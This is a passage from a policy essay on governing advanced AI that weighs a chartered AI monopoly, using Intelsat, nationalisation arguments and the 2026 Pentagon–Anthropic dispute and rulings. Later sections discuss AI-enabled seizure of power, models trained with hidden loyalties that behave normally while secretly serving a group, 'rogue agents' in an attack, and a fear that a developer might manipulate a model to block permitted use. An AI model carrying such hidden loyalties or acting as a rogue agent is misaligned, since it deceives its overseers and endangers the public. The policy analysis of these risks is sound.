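*Telecommunications* (Hecker 2005), testimony to Congress from its audit agency, describes how competition ended Intelsat's monopoly. Satellites became cheaper, and in 1984 President Reagan decided that the national interest required competing international systems. PanAmSat, an American company, began launching its own satellites in 1988, and undersea fibre-optic cables took much of the telephone traffic.

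The new companies complained that Intelsat had unfair advantages. Nobody could sue it, and many countries didn't tax it. Its members were mostly state telephone companies, many of which also decided which satellite operators could enter their countries' markets. An AGI consortium would have the same conflict of interest if member governments earned money from its models while deciding whether other developers were safe enough to license.

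Intelsat's members thought decisions by committee were too slow for a competitive market. Intelsat became a private company on 18 July 2001, and four investment firms bought it in January 2005. The defence company Lockheed Martin had bought Comsat in 2000. Intelsat later bought PanAmSat, went through bankruptcy, and in 2025 became part of SES, a Luxembourg competitor.

Intelsat is good evidence that governments can set up a joint monopoly in a valuable technology within a few years, but much weaker evidence about safety. A failed satellite cost its owners money, and nobody could copy it and use it as a weapon. The United States also controlled the rockets that Western countries needed to reach orbit, so a competitor could not easily start in secret. Forethought acknowledges that AGI would have far more important military uses, which would make governments reluctant to share it. The United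 States also depends on its allies for chips and the machines that make them, so those allies could demand more than they did in 1964. That would give the other members more power to check the project, but would probably slow the negotiations.

### The dispute over public ownership

Nationalising the AI companies, as Ackerman called for in 2026, would go further than Congress did with Comsat, which kept its private shareholders. A government that owned a laboratory could order it to pause without having to look for a legal basis, as officials did in June when they restricted Anthropic's models. It could also accept lower profits in return for more testing, and any profits would belong to the public.

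Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, disagrees. He has long argued that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone can show they will cause serious harm. In a 1994 history of the Bell System, he blamed government policy for much of AT&T's monopoly. If he is right about AT&T, a government that owned the leading AI company would be even more tempted to protect it from competitors, because the government would lose money when they succeeded. But AT&T also fought competitors itself, and private owners of an AI monopoly would have the same motive to do so.

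The older cases don't clearly support either side. The American government owned both Rocky Flats and the Navy's reactors, with opposite safety results. The state controlled EDF in France and, after Fukushima, Tokyo Electric in Japan, but both companies were still strictly supervised because a separate agency in each country had the power to say no. Without such an agency, the officials who ordered a pause would also have to explain the lost revenue to the treasury.

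Nationalisation would also be expensive, because the American Constitution requires the government to pay a fair price for property it takes. If the frontier businesses were worth $4 trillion together and the government borrowed at 4%, the interest would be $160 billion a year. Profits might cover the interest, but a government that needed those profits would be less willing to pause development. Buying the businesses would also not guarantee that their staff stayed. MacAskill expects that some of the best American researchers might be reluctant to work for a government project, and they could leave for a laboratory abroad.

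Congress could get the power to stop a dangerous model much more cheaply by passing a law that applied to private companies. Ackerman's proposal has a stronger case as a way to reduce the pressure to move faster, because such a law would leave in place the shareholders who want the next model sooner.

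## Abuse of power: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the danger of a single supplier

A government that controls an AI company enough to stop dangerous work may also be able to demand it. In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic disputed whether the company could limit how the military used its models. The Pentagon had other suppliers, and Anthropic had other customers. If Anthropic had been a regulated monopoly, the Pentagon would have had no other supplier, and Anthropic would have needed the government's permission to stay in business.

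### The two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed. Anthropic let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence. It always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a person making the decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude or switch the model off.

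In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept two, which concerned autonomous killing and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law does not account for what AI can do in surveillance. For instance, a law that lets officials look up public records may do little harm until AI can combine the records of everyone.

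The Pentagon had a serious argument too, since no army would want to depend on a supplier answering the phone. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had suggested that the military could call the company in real time to ask for an exception.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later noted that these threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

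### The ban and the other suppliers

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military, such as answering customers' emails.

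Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. He cited a law that Congress had passed in 2010 out of concern that adversaries might sabotage military computer systems. Anthropic was the first American company to receive the label, according to the entry for *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* in Clearinghouse's database of court cases. On 4 March, Michael was still exchanging draft contracts with Amodei and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

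Anthropic's main agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, but the company estimated that the full set of bans would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 alone. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about the label.

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. In a memo that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater". Hegseth had ordered in January that every Pentagon AI contract allow any lawful use, so the other suppliers had presumably accepted that term in some form. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on the military's AI portal on 31 August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). As of September, the Pentagon expected to finish moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by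 October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Even with several competitors available, the switch was expected to take about seven months.

Other parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's best model. In April the company offered agencies its new Mythos model for defending computer systems. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency had begun to use it.

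### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. Lin blocked the bans on 26 March while she considered the first case. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation under the second law. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supplies during a conflict, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

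In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand. The government's lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands, so their remaining argument was that the government could not trust Anthropic. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

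On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing military work that the contract allowed. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) explains that the Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work. Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic from the wider bans, including the one on contractors' unrelated business.

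Neither case is over. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider its ruling (Reuters, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding*, 2026). A bipartisan group of former officials supported the request and warned that the ruling threatened every defence contractor (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision...*, 2026). The full court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. The government's appeal in the California case was still open in October.

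### If there had been only one supplier

A monopoly would have made Anthropic's refusal much more powerful. Suppose the best AI is worth $10 billion a year to the military and the second-best supplier's is worth $9 billion. Losing the best supplier then costs the military $1 billion a year, but losing the only supplier would cost the full $10 billion. Hegseth could not have mentioned other vendors, and banning the company would have hurt the military more than anyone. A few unelected executives could have decided what the armed forces were able to do.

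But a monopoly would also have given the government much more power over Anthropic. The company could afford to lose an agreement worth at most $100 million a year because it had many other customers and needed no licence to serve them. A monopolist could lose its whole business if the government revoked or declined to renew its franchise. In the February dispute, officials had to stretch a law about sabotage to threaten Anthropic's other income, and a court stopped them. The supervisor of a monopoly could apply the same pressure quietly, by delaying approval of the next model.

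Each side could therefore make bigger threats, and the result would depend on which threats each could carry out. The government could not do without the only supplier, but it might be able to keep the model and replace the people in charge, just as California could have replaced PG&E's managers without cutting off anyone's gas. A trained model also keeps working after its makers leave, although the government would need skilled staff to build the next one. So the government would probably win a long dispute if it could get the weights.

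Government dependence on a single AI developer is bad for safety, because the government will hesitate to order the developer to stop but will have every reason to order it to carry on and do more. The franchise could also take away the company's right to refuse. Public utilities generally have to serve customers on reasonable terms, and a supervisor might decide that refusing a lawful military request was unreasonable.

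Competition also helped to make the dispute public. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic, although their employers could gain from its exclusion. Under a monopoly, most people with their expertise would work for the company in the dispute or for the government. The company and the government might also be too close for a dispute to arise. Forethought points out that the president's attention is limited, so each AI project would probably have closer ties to the government if there were fewer of them.

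### How AI could help someone seize power

The two uses that Anthropic refused are among those that would most help a would-be dictator. Rulers have always needed the cooperation of many people, who can refuse. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 to watch about 16 million people. In August 1991 an attempted coup in Moscow failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. AI that could read everyone's messages would replace most of the secret police, and reliable autonomous weapons would replace soldiers who might disobey. This part of the argument doesn't require a monopoly, since a government could buy such systems from any of several companies.

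A monopoly matters more for the risk of hidden loyalties. A developer could train a model to secretly serve one person or group while behaving normally for everyone else. If the model later ran much of the government or the army, that person or group could take control without persuading anyone. Katsas had a milder version of this concern, that Anthropic might build its own policy views into Claude before delivering it. Lin noted in the ruling that the Pentagon and cloud companies test each new Claude model before using it, and that the government never explained why this was not enough. But such tests might well miss a loyalty that affected the model's behavior only in rare circumstances.

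Having more outside experts would improve the odds of finding a hidden loyalty in a model. If a supervisor working alone had a 30% chance of noticing one, four independent groups with the same ability would have a 1 − 0.7^4, or about 76%, chance that at least one of them noticed it. The true gain would be smaller, because the groups would use similar methods and competitors can't see inside each other's laboratories. Investigators also need AI to help them read the records. When outsiders studied OpenAI's rogue agents, they relied on a model that had taken part in the attack. They could at least have asked a competitor for a model, which a monopoly's supervisor couldn't do.

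The remaining danger is that one group could have exclusive access to the best AI. If that AI were much better than anyone else's at hacking, planning and persuasion, courts, legislators and journalists would struggle to notice what the group was doing or resist it. A sole developer would have no competitor forcing it to sell its best model, so it could reserve that model for its own managers or a few officials. Forethought warns that the worst result could be a permanent dictatorship. It adds that even without a coup, ordinary people would have less say in their future because they would have worse tools.

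A monopoly would add less to these risks if one company were going to pull far ahead anyway, because most of the danger would exist even without the monopoly.

### Safeguards inside a single project

A charter could limit the project to training models and let other companies adapt and sell them. This would spread access, but the models would still need inspection, because a hidden loyalty in the original model might survive in every product based on it.

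Bans on lobbying, advertising and media investments would restrain a traditional company, which has to buy influence, more than a developer whose model already answered most people's questions about politics. That developer could influence people by changing the model's answers. A supervisor would need to test the model for political bias and be able to compare the version the public used with the version it had approved.

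The charter could help other institutions keep up by requiring the project to give courts, legislators and independent researchers models close to the ones its own staff and the executive branch used. Giving everyone access would be riskier, since some of the same abilities would help attackers. The law would have to define who qualified, and the project should not make that choice.

Several overseers would be harder to corrupt than one. If a dangerous order needed the consent of three bodies, and each had a 20% chance of giving in to improper pressure, all three would give in only 0.2^3 = 0.8% of the time. That figure assumes the bodies are independent. If one president could dismiss all three heads, the chance might be close to 20% again, so Congress, the courts and state governments would be better choices than three federal agencies. The consent requirement should apply to new uses but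 not to emergency stops, because otherwise three bodies would have to agree before anyone could switch off a dangerous model.

If the franchise expired after five years, its supporters would need a majority in Congress to renew it, rather than opponents needing one to revoke it. But by then the country might depend on the project too much for Congress to let the franchise lapse. The time limit would be more effective if the law also kept another organisation ready to take over.

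Forethought warns that a very powerful project could still ignore all these safeguards. Events in 2026 give some reason for hope, because the government obeyed Lin's first order for more than five months while contesting it in court. But court orders work because many officials are willing to follow them, and AI could replace those officials. The courts were also slow. Lin issued that order within a month of the ban, but her final ruling came six months after the ban, and another court soon reached a different answer on a closely related question.

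Safeguards would probably last longer if the project's managers could not break them on their own. For example, an independent company could own the data centres and refuse to run any model that the supervisor had not approved, so the project would need that company's cooperation as well as its own staff's. This safeguard would still fail if the government and the project worked together to take over the data centres, so it protects better against a rogue company than against a rogue president.

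### The argument for a charter

Keeping several companies might not disperse power very much. A handful of executives already make decisions that affect more than a billion users, and no public charter governs those decisions. Hegseth complained that "unelected tech executives" should not determine the fate of the armed forces. He made the point to demand unrestricted access, but it is a fair objection to letting companies set the rules. Anthropic's next chief executive, for example, could drop both limits without asking anyone.

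Competition also made the limits much weaker. It gave Anthropic the freedom to refuse, but it let the Pentagon go to suppliers that, according to Hegseth, had never raised the same concerns. If a company that forbids a dangerous use loses the contract to a competitor with a similar product, companies are under pressure to allow more such uses, even if each of them builds its models carefully. A monopoly's charter could forbid mass surveillance of citizens by any customer, including the government, and there would be no other domestic supplier.

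A charter would also make the rules public and enforceable in court. Anthropic's limits were terms in a contract, which the two sides could renegotiate privately. If Congress wrote the limits into a charter, neither the company nor the Defense Secretary could change them without another vote. That is an advantage over leaving the limits to each company, although a government that wanted to abuse the technology would need to change only one charter.

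Congress could get most of this advantage without a monopoly by banning the dangerous uses, whoever supplied the model. In July 2026 a defence bill contained a narrower protection, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026). It would stop the government from labelling an American company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms, but the Pentagon could still buy the same service from a company that accepted them.
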